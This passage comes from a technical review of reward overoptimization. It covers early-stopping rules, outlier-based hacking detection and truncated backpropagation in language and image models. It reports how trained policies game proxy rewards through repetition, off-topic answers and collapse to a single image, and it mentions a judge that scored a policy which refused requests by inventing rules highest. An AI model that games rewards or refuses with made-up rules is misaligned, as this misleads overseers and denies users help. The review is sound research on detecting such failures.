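If the developer knows only that the angle is at most 30°, the rule stops training at the bend, because 0.34 is less than 0.5. Stopping there avoids the loss of 0.17 in the last row but gives up the gain of 0.77 in the row above. The proxy reward is the same in all three rows, so the developer cannot use it to tell them apart.

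The rule is optimal in the worst case. Up to the stopping point, every step raises the true reward if the true reward's direction is within $\theta$ of the proxy's. At the stopping point, even the best available direction gains too little proxy reward to guarantee a further increase. Any other policy is therefore worse than the stopped one under at least one true reward that the developer cannot rule out. Karwowski and colleagues state the result for policies along the path, where the stopped policy has the highest true reward in the worst permitted case. In the example, that worst-case reward is 0.87 at the bend and 0.69 at the end.

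The stopping rule passes the guarantee test because a theorem shows that, with the setting $\theta$, no true reward is lost by training too long. The same reasoning gives a penalty that applies to all policies instead of a single path. It rewards the component of $\rho_\pi$ along the proxy direction and subtracts $\tan\theta$ times the length of the perpendicular component. No similar formula sets the weight of a KL penalty. Karwowski and colleagues tested only the stopping rule.

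### What the guarantee costs

The tests used small simulated environments. In some, an agent crosses a grid, and one of these grids has a cliff the agent may slip off. In others, the agent moves through a branching tree or between states with random transitions. For each environment, Karwowski and colleagues drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They varied the strength of optimization in two ways, and both gave similar results.

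True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This percentage depends on how the rewards were drawn, so it does not predict how often a carefully designed proxy would fail. The falls do show that overoptimization can occur without a neural network or a learned reward model. When the angle between the true and proxy rewards was larger, true reward peaked earlier and fell further. The number of states made no significant difference, but the falls were slightly smaller for agents that discounted the future more heavily.

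In the runs that varied optimization strength through a bonus for random behaviour, the stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also lost much of the true reward that full optimization would have earned.

| Environment | Mean loss of true reward | Median loss | Middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% | 0% to 15% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% | 0.1% to 36% |
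| Grid | 29% | 21% | 4% to 46% |
| Grid with a preferred path | 41% | 36% | 8% to 70% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 13% to 72% |

In about four fifths of the cases, true reward did not fall during training, so stopping early could only reduce it or leave it unchanged. Even where true reward would have fallen, stopping early often lost more reward than it saved. A line fitted to those cases suggests that stopping early gave a net gain on average only when it prevented a fall of more than about 0.21, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The line explains only 23% of the variation, so individual cases differed widely. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for settings where avoiding a fall is essential.

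### Where the angle would come from

The rule uses one number about the true reward, the angle $\theta$, and its guarantee fails if the developer underestimates that angle. An overestimate preserves the guarantee but stops training sooner than necessary. If the developer had assumed an angle of 15° in the last row of the first table, the threshold would have been 0.26, training would have continued past the bend, and true reward would have fallen by 0.17. Karwowski and colleagues note that, in the worst case, an underestimate can lead to as much overoptimization as having no rule.

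*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* suggests estimating the angle $\theta$ between the proxy and true rewards from the method and amount of data used to learn the proxy, or from expert judgments of the true reward. Both are difficult for language models because $\theta$ gives equal weight to every state and action. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong discussion calls this uniform weighting a strange choice and argues that closeness should depend on which futures are likely. Nearly all strings of tokens are nonsense that no sensible policy would produce, yet they would dominate the correlation that defines $\theta$. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence of the size of the angle.

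A language model also starts very close to many faces of the polytope because it gives almost no probability to most strings, so the first straight segment may be extremely short. The rule requires the distance between successive policies, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that estimating the frequencies from samples may take a lot of resources and produce noisy results. The rule passes the access test only where a developer can bound the angle without measuring true reward, which seems unlikely for a general-purpose chatbot.

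A developer who can obtain some measurements of true reward could use the stopping rule to decide when to collect them. The developer would train until the rule's stopping point, then collect enough judgments to improve the proxy and reduce the bound on its angle to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to the best policy for the true reward if the measurements shrink the bound towards zero. The process resembles the retraining rounds of Wolf and colleagues, except that they trained for a fixed number of steps in each round. Karwowski and colleagues have not tested the process on a large model.

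### Finding the peak from a sample of true scores

A developer who has true scores for some responses can estimate where the true reward peaks, which is much easier if there is only one peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, examine methods such as best-of-$n$, in which a single number sets the amount of optimization. They replace each response's proxy reward with its percentile $u$, between 0 and 1, among the starting policy's responses. The percentile of the response that best-of-$n$ selects then has density $nu^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as $n$ grows.

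By their theorem, average true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ increases, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem requires that more optimization shift probability towards higher percentiles in a regular way, as happens both in best-of-$n$ and along the exponential path that early stopping follows in the idealized case. True reward need only be bounded and never negative.

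That last condition is too weak. Suppose true reward is 0 below the 50th percentile, 1 from the 50th to the 99th, 0 from the 99th to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Its average is 0.93 at $n=6$, 0.06 at $n=500$ and 0.63 at $n=10{,}000$, so the curve changes direction twice. The answers to the riddle in the experiments of Gao and colleagues (the sponge, the tornado and the pothole) followed a similar pattern. For best-of-$n$, the conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the percentile rises. This is plausible for averages over many prompts, where irregularities in single prompts partly cancel.

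When the curve has a single peak, a few measurements can locate it. If true reward is higher at $n=16$ than at both $n=4$ and $n=64$, the peak lies between 4 and 64, and there is no higher one beyond. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the peak from a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. With $v(u)$ as the true reward at percentile $u$, it looks for the $n$ at which the slope of the curve is zero:

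$$\int_0^1 v(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

They also apply it to soft best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ responses and picks one at random, with probability that grows exponentially with the response's proxy reward. At the best setting, the covariance between $v(u)$ and $u$ is zero. The peak of idealized early stopping satisfies the same kind of condition, with proxy reward in place of $u$.

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the highest-scoring ones. When it was wrong for the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-$n$ got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ once $n$ reached roughly 50. They also trained 44-million-parameter reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold reward model. Tuning found the peak when true reward rose and then fell, but the best setting was no optimization when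 the proxy disagreed with the gold reward from the start.

HedgeTune uses true scores directly, but only in a one-time calibration. The scores could come from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every response. But to locate a peak near $n=1{,}000$, a developer needs true scores for responses in roughly the top 0.1% by proxy reward, since best-of-1,000 mostly selects from these. A random sample of 1,000 responses contains only about one. The judge must also be reliable on these responses. Liu and colleagues' gold judge gave its highest score to a policy that refused requests by inventing rules, so a search guided by that judge would not have stopped early.

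Calibration is harder for reinforcement learning than for best-of-$n$. Best-of-$n$ selects from a fixed set of responses that a developer can score in advance, while training produces new kinds of responses. A sample scored before training may contain none of the exploits that appear later, so rules for when to stop training must use some signal from the run itself.

### Outliers in a reward model's representation

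*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a signal that requires no new judgments during training. Its reward model compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the reward from that vector alone. The model's training objective penalizes information in the vector that does not help predict human preferences. An earlier version of the work, *InfoRM* (2024), linked outliers among these vectors to overoptimization.

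To detect outliers, Miao and colleagues compute the mean $\bar z$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the vectors for the starting policy's responses. The squared distance of a new response with vector $z$ is

$$D^2=(z-\bar z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\bar z).$$

This formula, the squared Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting policy's responses vary little. If those responses are roughly normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a known distribution. A response counts as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses would be at least that far out. The share of outliers in a batch is the warning signal.

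They tested the signal on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. To identify reward hacking, they asked GPT-4 to look for severe repetition, excessive caution and answers that strayed from the question. One response about soil for cacti, for instance, went on to give advice about moving succulents indoors and then outdoors. The responses GPT-4 flagged lay far from the starting policy's responses, while the trained policy's other responses mostly stayed close. When the policy trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers was low at first and later rose sharply.

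On Llama2-7B, stopping in response to this signal gave a higher win rate than either full training with an ordinary reward model or training with a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4 on the AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful datasets. Miao and colleagues had tried eight penalty weights from 0.0001 to 1, so the penalty weight was reasonably well tuned. However, they did not compare the methods at equal KL divergence, so the result does not show whether stopping early would still beat the penalty at the same divergence.

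The choice of datasets may also have favoured early stopping, because the stopping experiment did not test responses to harmful requests. The KL penalty was much more competitive on that task in another comparison on the same model. Policies trained with the compressed reward model won 64% of pairs against KL-penalized policies and lost 10% on Anthropic-Helpful, but won 35% and lost 28% on Anthropic-Harmless, which tests responses to harmful requests.

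This rule relies on the preference labels that trained the second reward model and on the assumption that good responses resemble the starting policy's. It needs no true scores during the run, so it comes closer to passing the access test than HedgeTune does. But no theorem establishes what share of outliers is too many. The rule could flag a policy that learned a better kind of answer and miss one that made a common flaw slightly more frequent. The compression cannot remove a bias in the preference labels. The rule also depends on the specially trained reward model. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary one did not reliably indicate hacking.

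### Stopping when held-out evaluations decline

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared computers. The system evaluates each model at intervals on a measure that training does not optimize, such as a benchmark. It ends the job after two consecutive declines and keeps the best saved version. The rule needs no estimate of the proxy's error because the system measures a substitute for true reward throughout the run.

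Each test simulated 200 jobs, and in the main test 80% used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 60% of those, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the rest it kept improving, apart from noise. The rule stopped 99.3% of the overoptimizing jobs and 1.5% of the healthy ones, and 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were overoptimizing.

Two rules that did not use the evaluations did much worse. Stopping every reinforcement learning job at 65% of its planned length caught all the overoptimizing jobs but also ended 64.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping jobs when the training loss leveled off caught only 38.3% of the overoptimizing ones, because the loss levels off in healthy jobs too.

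The results depend on how noisy and how frequent the evaluations are. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, 91.3% of the jobs the rule stopped were overoptimizing. At 0.12, this fell to 81.1%, and the rule missed about 30% of the overoptimizing jobs. Requiring four declines instead of two made the rule almost useless, because it stopped only two jobs instead of 93.

Waiting for two declines also delays detection. If the model is evaluated every 15% of the run and peaks at the 60% mark, training continues until at least the 90% mark. The delay wastes computing time but does not reduce the final model's quality, because the system has kept the earlier version. Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24.1% of the planned computation, compared with 9.9% at intervals of 15% and 0.7% at intervals of 30%.

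The main weakness is that Zhang and colleagues generated the training curves themselves. Every overoptimizing job had one clear peak and every healthy job improved steadily, which favours a rule that looks for consecutive declines. They say the main missing test is replaying the rule on real training records. If true reward fell before rising, one of the four shapes Khalaf and colleagues describe, the rule could end a job just before it started to improve.

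The rule also cannot detect reward hacking that leaves the evaluation score unchanged. Wahi reports that editing a prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not improve, but it never declined either, so a rule that waits for a decline would have let the optimization continue.

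## How does truncating backpropagation change what is learned?

Truncated backpropagation alters every update by leaving out the parameters' effects through the early steps of a computation. Unlike a stopping rule, it doesn't limit the number of updates. Developers mostly use it to save memory, since full backpropagation has to keep or recompute the intermediate results of every step. Whether it also protects true reward depends on how the omitted part of the gradient would have changed the parameters.

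### Which terms truncation deletes

In a computation of $N$ steps, $x_s=f_\theta(x_{s-1})$, with reward $r(x_N)$, truncation keeps only the last $K$ of the $N$ contributions to the gradient. Let $J_s$ be the derivative of $x_s$ with respect to $x_{s-1}$ at fixed parameters. The contribution of step $s$ is then

$$g_s=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_N}\,J_N J_{N-1}\cdots J_{s+1}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_{s-1})}{\partial\theta},$$

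and truncation deletes $g_1$ to $g_{N-K}$ by treating $x_{N-K}$ as a constant. Every deleted term contains at least $K$ of the factors $J$, so their size largely determines how much truncation matters.

In some chains, truncation slows learning without changing what is learned. Let $x_1=\theta$ and $x_2=\theta x_1=\theta^2$. The full derivative of $x_2$ is $2\theta$, and each step contributes $\theta$. With $K=1$, only the second step's contribution remains, so the truncated gradient is half the full one at every point. Training takes the same path to the same optimum at half the speed, and doubling the learning rate undoes the truncation. If the proxy's optimum is an exploit, the truncated run still reaches it.

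Now let $x_1=\theta$ and $x_2=\theta-2x_1=-\theta$. The full derivative of $x_2$ is $-1$, but with $K=1$ the truncated derivative is $+1$. Suppose the reward is $-\tfrac12(x_2-1)^2$, which is highest at $\theta=-1$. Truncated gradient flow from zero obeys $d\theta/dt=1+\theta$, so $\theta=e^t-1$, and the parameter moves away from the optimum ever faster. By $t=3$ the reward has fallen from $-0.5$ to about $-200$, and a smaller learning rate only delays this.

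Increasing the truncation depth $K$ can increase the error. Two more steps of the same rule, $x_s=\theta-2x_{s-1}$, give $x_4=-5\theta$, and the derivative of $x_4$ depends on $K$ as follows.

| Truncation depth $K$ | Derivative of $x_4$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 (full) | −5 | 0 |

In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) also see no reason to expect truncation bias to fall steadily as backpropagation depth grows in algorithms that tune other learning algorithms.

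Truncation can therefore reverse the direction of an update, and it does nothing to limit how far many updates can go.

### Why no penalty corresponds to a truncation depth

With several parameters, the truncated update need not be the gradient of any objective. For example, let $x_1=b$ and $x_2=ax_1+b$, with parameters $a$ and $b$ and reward $x_2$. The full gradient is $(b,\ a+1)$. With $K=1$, the update is $(b,\ 1)$, because truncation treats $x_1$ as a constant. If this update were the gradient of some function, the derivative of its first entry with respect to $b$ would equal the derivative of its second entry with respect to $a$, since both would be the same mixed second derivative. These derivatives are 1 and 0, so no such function exists.

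Adding up the apparent gains along a closed path gives the same result. On the path from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and back to $(0,0)$, the truncated gradient implies reward changes of $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $0$. These sum to 1, whereas the changes in any function of $a$ and $b$ would sum to 0 around a closed path.

Training with a penalty follows the gradient of a function, the proxy reward minus the penalty. So in this example, no penalty of any form or weight reproduces truncation at $K=1$. No general theory converts $K$ into a penalty the way existing theory converts a stopping time into a ridge or KL penalty.

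Truncation can also change the parameter values that training converges to. Suppose a model uses the same parameter $\theta$ for two prompts. For the first, $x_2=\theta+x_1=2\theta$. For the second, the last step ignores $x_1$, so $x_2=\theta$. The proxy reward penalizes the squared distance of each output from 1. Full gradients lead to $\theta=0.6$, the proxy's optimum, while truncated gradients lead to $\theta=2/3$. Truncation helps if the best value under the true reward is 0.7 and harms if it is 0.5, and the choice of $K$ does not make either case more likely.

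*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training an image generator through the last $K$ denoising steps is equivalent to a regression in which the targets for those steps are shifted towards higher reward and the targets for earlier steps are not. The regression has a loss function, which may seem to conflict with the account above, but this loss is not one fixed objective throughout training. Its gradient treats the sampled images and the shifts as fixed, although both change as the model changes.

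### How large the truncation bias is

If $g$ is the full gradient and $g_K$ the truncated one, the relative bias is $\delta=\|g_K-g\|/\|g\|$. It is 0.5 in the first toy chain and 2 in the second. A value below 1 guarantees that a small enough step raises the proxy reward, because

$$g_K\cdot g\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\|g\|^2>0.$$

Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, analyze recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence by applying the same parameters at each position. They assume that the training signal eventually shrinks, on average, by at least a factor $q<1$ with each further step back. The deleted terms then add up to at most a constant times

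$$\frac{q^K}{1-q}.$$

If the gradient signal shrinks by exactly 10% per step on its way back and the contributions all point the same way, truncating at 10 steps removes about 35% of a long chain's gradient, and truncating at 50 steps removes 0.5%. If the signal grows instead, the bias has no such bound.

The same expression appears when the computation is itself an optimization. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) proves a bound with $q=1-\nu\alpha$ for gradient descent with step size $\nu$ on an inner problem whose curvature is at least $\alpha$. *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property* (Schiller and Müller, 2026) extends the idea to training on short windows cut from a long sequence. A window lacks information about what comes before and after it, and the resulting error decays exponentially with distance from either edge.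 Schiller and Müller therefore propose computing gradients over a wide window and using only the contributions from its middle.

Measurements on language models show that truncation can remove most of the gradient. In *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, Merin (2026) examined models that pass their hidden state through the same block of layers several times. The table gives the median relative bias on held-out text for four of these models.

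| Model | Loops | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | 32 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Parcae-140m | 16 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| SmolLM2, converted to loop | 8 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.015 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0 (full) |

In the first three models, the signal shrinks by 12%, 20% and 65% per loop as it travels back, and $q^K$ predicts the bias fairly well. In Ouro, the signal grows. Once the number of loops is well above $K$, adding more barely changes the bias. Fine-tuning changes the bias by 0.07 to 0.22 within 300 steps on three of four models, so a $K$ chosen before training will not produce the same bias throughout.

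Even a large gradient bias may raise the loss only slightly. When Merin fine-tuned Parcae by backpropagating through only one of 32 loops, the loss was about 0.04 nats higher than with full gradients. For comparison, training the loop at all lowered the loss by 0.18 nats.

Aicher and colleagues turn their bound into a rule for setting $K$. During training they estimate how fast the signal decays, then choose the smallest depth that keeps the relative bias below a tolerance $\delta$. If the bias stays below $\delta<1$ throughout, the full gradient still shrinks towards zero, though the bound on its size is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\delta)$. This is a principled way to choose a truncation depth that keeps training faithful to its objective. If that objective is a proxy reward, training still heads towards a point where the proxy reward stops improving, so in the long run the rule offers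 no more protection against overoptimization than a lower learning rate.

A fixed $K$ can violate the condition near an optimum, as it did in the two-prompt example, because the full gradient vanishes there and the truncated one may not. Truncation can therefore keep a long run away from the proxy's optimum only where the bias is large relative to the gradient. The theorems bound how far from stationary such a run can end up, but they do not establish whether it moves towards higher true reward.

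### Random truncation with and without reweighting

*Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2017) removes the bias that truncation introduces into the gradient by cutting the backward pass at random points. At each step back, the algorithm stops with probability $c$ and otherwise multiplies the backpropagated signal by $1/(1-c)$. A contribution from $j$ steps back survives with probability $(1-c)^j$ and is weighted by $(1-c)^{-j}$ when it does, so its average weight is 1. The stopping probability can vary from step to step, as long as each step's multiplier is computed from that step's probability.

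Removing the bias makes the gradient estimate noisier. With a chance $c=0.1$ of a cut at each step, a contribution from 50 steps back survives in about one of every 194 passes and is then multiplied by 194. Tallec and Ollivier reduce this noise by making a cut less likely the longer the pass has already run, so that the weights grow as a power of the length instead of exponentially.

Tallec and Ollivier's main test resembles the second toy chain on a larger scale. In a row of 23 agents, each passes half its value to its left-hand neighbour at every time step. The ten leftmost agents receive a signal $\theta$ and the other thirteen receive $-\theta$. The aim is to bring the leftmost agent's value to 1. In the long run, that value is $20\theta-26\theta=-6\theta$, but the positive influence arrives first. They compare $\theta$ to the daily dose of a drug whose effects appear after various delays.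 Ordinary truncated backpropagation diverged with windows of 10 and 100 steps, although a signal can cross the row in 23 steps. It converged with a window of 200. The reweighted version converged in all five runs with an average window of about 16.

The bias mattered much less on ordinary text. A network predicting the next character reached a test error of 1.40 bits per character with reweighting and 1.43 with fixed windows of 50 characters.

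Random truncation without the weights remains biased, as Tallec and Ollivier point out. *AlignProp*, a method for training image generators, works this way. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, draw $K$ uniformly between 0 and 50 for each update and cite Tallec and Ollivier's work as showing that random lengths mitigate the bias, but their formula has no reweighting factors. A contribution from $j$ steps before the end enters only if $K$ is at least $j$, so the average update is approximately

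$$\sum_{j=0}^{49}\left(1-\frac{j}{50}\right)g_{N-j}.$$

*AlignProp* gradually reduces the weight of earlier denoising steps, whereas a fixed truncation depth drops every step before the cutoff. The last step has full weight, a step halfway through has half, and the first has about 2%. An unbiased version would multiply the earliest contributions by about 50.

Reweighting would probably have defeated the purpose of random truncation. Prabhudesai and colleagues adopted random truncation because full backpropagation soon made the model draw the same image for every prompt, and reweighting restores the full gradient on average. If random depths protect the model, the likely reasons are the taper and the smaller average update, not the removal of bias.

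### Trading bias for variance

Truncation can improve training even when computing full gradients is feasible, because the gradient contributions from distant steps may be mostly noise. If each step back multiplies a disturbance by 1.2, fifty steps multiply it by about 9,100. Dropping the distant contributions biases the gradient but removes the variance they add.

Suppose a chain has 30 steps, and the gradient contribution from $j$ steps before the end averages $0.8^j$, with independent noise of standard deviation $0.1\times1.2^j$. The full gradient then averages about 5.

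| Truncation depth $K$ | Bias | Noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 30 (full) | 0 | 36 | 36 |

The best depth here is 9. At full depth, a single estimate contains seven times as much noise as signal.

Early steps can make the derivative inaccurate even without noise. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) studies computations that converge to a solution, such as gradient descent on an inner problem. The goal is to find the derivative of that solution, but backpropagation differentiates the steps taken to reach it, and the first steps are far from the solution. If each step multiplies the computation's error by $q<1$, the paper's bound on the derivative's error after $n$ steps includes a term proportional to $nq^{n-1}$. For $q=0.9$, this term grows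 for the first nine steps before it declines. Leaving early steps out of the derivative reduces the error and saves memory.

In both cases, truncation gives a better estimate of the direction that raises the training objective. A developer with a flawed proxy then optimizes it more efficiently, which may cause overoptimization sooner. But reducing noise could also raise the true reward reached at a given KL divergence, because noisy updates move a policy without improving it. This could happen even if the policy is just as prone to exploiting the proxy's errors.

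Evolution strategies avoid long backward passes. They randomly perturb the parameters, run the whole computation and move towards the perturbations that did best. This follows a smoothed version of the objective, which helps when the original is rugged, but it needs more samples as the number of parameters grows. Vuorio and colleagues compared this approach with several truncated estimators over long horizons and found none good enough for training complex learning rules.

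### Short-horizon bias

Some training methods truncate the objective as well as the gradient. A common example is tuning a learning rate by differentiating through training. Full runs take thousands of updates, so developers usually simulate perhaps a hundred and choose the rate that gives the lowest loss after the last one. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found that this selects learning rates too small by orders of magnitude.

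They explain the effect with a noisy quadratic loss. Each parameter has its best value at zero and a curvature $s$, but each update sees a minimum shifted by random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With learning rate $\eta$ and no momentum, the average squared distance $A$ from the best value changes in one update to

$$(1-\eta s)^2A+\eta^2s^2\sigma^2.$$

The first term is progress and the second is added noise. The learning rate that minimizes the expected loss after a single update is

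$$\eta=\frac{\sum_i s_i^2A_i}{\sum_i s_i^3\,(A_i+\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The powers of $s$ mean that directions of high curvature dominate this choice.

Suppose there are two parameters, a strong one with $s=1$ and a weak one with $s=0.01$. The strong one starts at 1 and its minimum has noise of variance 1. The weak one starts at 20 and has no noise. The greedy schedule always uses the best rate for the next update. Its rate starts at 0.52, reaches 0.13 by the tenth update and keeps falling. The patient schedule holds the rate at 1 for 240 updates, then lowers it over the last ten. The table gives the expected loss above the minimum.

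| Updates | Greedy schedule | Patient schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 2.14 |
| 250 | 1.4 | 0.06 |

The greedy schedule does better at first because a low learning rate quickly reduces the noise in the strong direction. It then makes little progress in the weak direction, where most of the remaining loss lies.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 1,000 parameters, tuning momentum as well. After 250 updates, the loss was 63.86 with the greedy schedule, 42.19 with the best fixed settings and 4.25 with a schedule optimized for the whole run. The bias requires both noise and unequal curvature. Without noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimized one. They also prove that the greedy schedule without momentum is optimal when all directions have the same curvature and noise.

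Real networks behaved the same way. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues tuned how quickly the learning rate decays, using horizons from 100 to 20,000 updates. After 20,000 updates, the training loss was over a thousand times higher with the schedule tuned on 100 updates than with the one tuned on 20,000. When they adjusted learning rates during training, removing the noise from the simulated updates did not fix the problem and produced rates so large that training became unstable.

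The short-horizon loss is itself a flawed proxy, and optimizing it harder can make the final result worse. In early experiments, Wu and colleagues saw poorly optimized learning rates get stuck at values that happened to work well. They warn against relying on this, because optimizing the learning rates better would make training worse.

When the tuned rate is too small, weak directions stay mostly unlearned, much as they do with early stopping. This could protect a policy if its proxy's errors are mainly in those directions. But the protection would be accidental, and its strength would depend on gradient noise rather than the size of the proxy's errors.

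Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training*, argue that the bias from truncation mainly affects settings that determine how fast training converges, such as learning rates, rather than settings that determine where it converges, such as the choice of training data. A simple example supports this. Suppose each update moves a parameter a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a target $\phi$. Differentiating the final parameter with respect to $\phi$ through only the last $K$ updates gives $1-(1-\eta)^K$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $K=5$, this is 0.41, whereas differentiating through all the updates of a long run gives nearly 1, so the truncated gradient is too small but has the right sign. In experiments with heart recordings, Raghu and colleagues learned how strongly to distort the training data by differentiating through one update of fine-tuning, and the results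 were not very sensitive to using more.

Short horizons do not always lead to worse learning rates either. Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021), in *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, tuned learning rates, momentum and weight decay on small datasets by differentiating through the last five updates. Differentiating through all 4,000 updates did not improve the results. Those runs used the whole dataset for every update, so they had no sampling noise, which may be why the short horizon introduced no visible bias. The longer version also adjusted the settings only 30 times. On a larger image dataset with sampling noise, approximate gradients did slightly better than exact ones over the same five updates. Clarke and colleagues suggest that errors in the gradient may have kept their method from reaching the short-horizon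 optimum. If so, this is another case where optimizing a flawed proxy less strongly gave a better result.

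## Does truncating backpropagation reduce reward hacking in diffusion models?

Developers who fine-tune an image generator with the gradient of a reward must choose how many denoising steps to backpropagate through. Two research groups published experiments on this choice in 2023, and their results seem to conflict. One group truncated backpropagation because full gradients had ruined its model. The other found that truncation raised the proxy reward further in the same number of updates, which a guard against overoptimization should not do. Later work on images and video suggests that the choice of reward and the length of training matter at least as much as the truncation depth.

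### Two results from 2023

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generated each image in 50 denoising steps. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of weights added to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Their main proxy reward was Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), the output of a model that predicts which of two images people prefer for a given prompt. Their method, DRaFT, backpropagates this score through the last $K$ denoising steps.

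Prabhudesai and colleagues used nearly the same generator, also with 50 steps. Under full backpropagation it collapsed to a single image within two epochs, which led them to randomize $K$. The table gives the HPSv2 scores from both papers. The *AlignProp* scores appear to use a scale ten times larger, so the table shows them divided by ten.

| Truncation depth $K$ | DRaFT | *AlignProp* |
|---|---|---|
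| Before fine-tuning | 0.270 | 0.274 to 0.286 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 0.350 | not reported |
| 10 | 0.343 | 0.314 |
| 30 | 0.312 | not reported |
| 50 (full) | 0.303 | not reported |
| Random, 0 to 50 | not reported | 0.330 |

The two columns come from different prompts and amounts of training, so only the trend within each is informative. With DRaFT, the proxy reward, HPSv2, was highest at small depths and much lower at 30 and 50, while with AlignProp it rose with depth. Neither trend shows which depth gives the best pictures, because training maximized HPSv2.

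Reward hacking can also occur in truncated runs. Clark and colleagues also trained on the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates pictures from 1 to 10, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The pictures improved at first, but the model eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time, even when the gradient passed through only the last step ($K=1$). Their models trained with $K=1$ on HPSv2 or PickScore, a similar preference model, lost variety and photorealism. Another model, trained on a mixture of rewards, sometimes produced elaborate pictures for prompts that asked for a simple style.

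Prabhudesai and colleagues saw something similar with ReFL, an earlier method that stops denoising before the end, predicts the finished picture in one step and backpropagates through only that step. By the 14th update, ReFL had overoptimized without changing what the pictures showed. In a separate comparison on the HPSv2 reward, human raters preferred pictures from *AlignProp*, which uses deeper gradients, to ReFL's 71% of the time for quality and 65% for their match to the prompt. However, this comparison does not hold the proxy reward fixed.

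### Why short gradients trained better

Clark and colleagues trace the poor results at large depths mainly to exploding gradients, since the length of the gradient grew with $K$. They limited the damage by clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a chosen threshold. With $K=50$, a threshold of 0.001 improved training substantially, while a threshold of 1,000 hindered it. With $K=1$, thresholds across this range gave almost identical results. Even with clipping, $K=50$ still performed worse than $K=1$, though by a smaller margin.

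One likely reason is that clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction. If a few very large contributions from early steps dominate the sum, the clipped gradient still points in their direction. Clark and colleagues measured the angle between the $K=1$ gradient and gradients with larger $K$, and found that they were nearly perpendicular once $K$ exceeded 30.

The right angle between the truncated and full gradients may reflect noise in the full gradient more than error in the truncated one. A gradient from a single batch combines the average direction of improvement with noise. If the noise is seven times as large as the signal, as in the earlier example of a 30-step chain, the estimate lies 82° from the true direction. This could explain why $K=1$ succeeds even though a small step perpendicular to the full gradient should not change the proxy reward. The measured angles are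 not enough to tell whether noise or truncation error is responsible.

Training with a gradient through only the last denoising step alters the whole denoising process, because every step shares the same weights. Truncation therefore doesn't limit the harm from a bad reward by confining training to fine detail. Clark and colleagues tested this by using the trained weights for only part of the process and the original weights for the rest. The pictures barely changed when the trained weights were used for just the last few steps. The trained weights had to be used for at least 10 to 20 steps to make a substantial difference, and using them early in the process mattered as well.

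### What could reconcile the two papers

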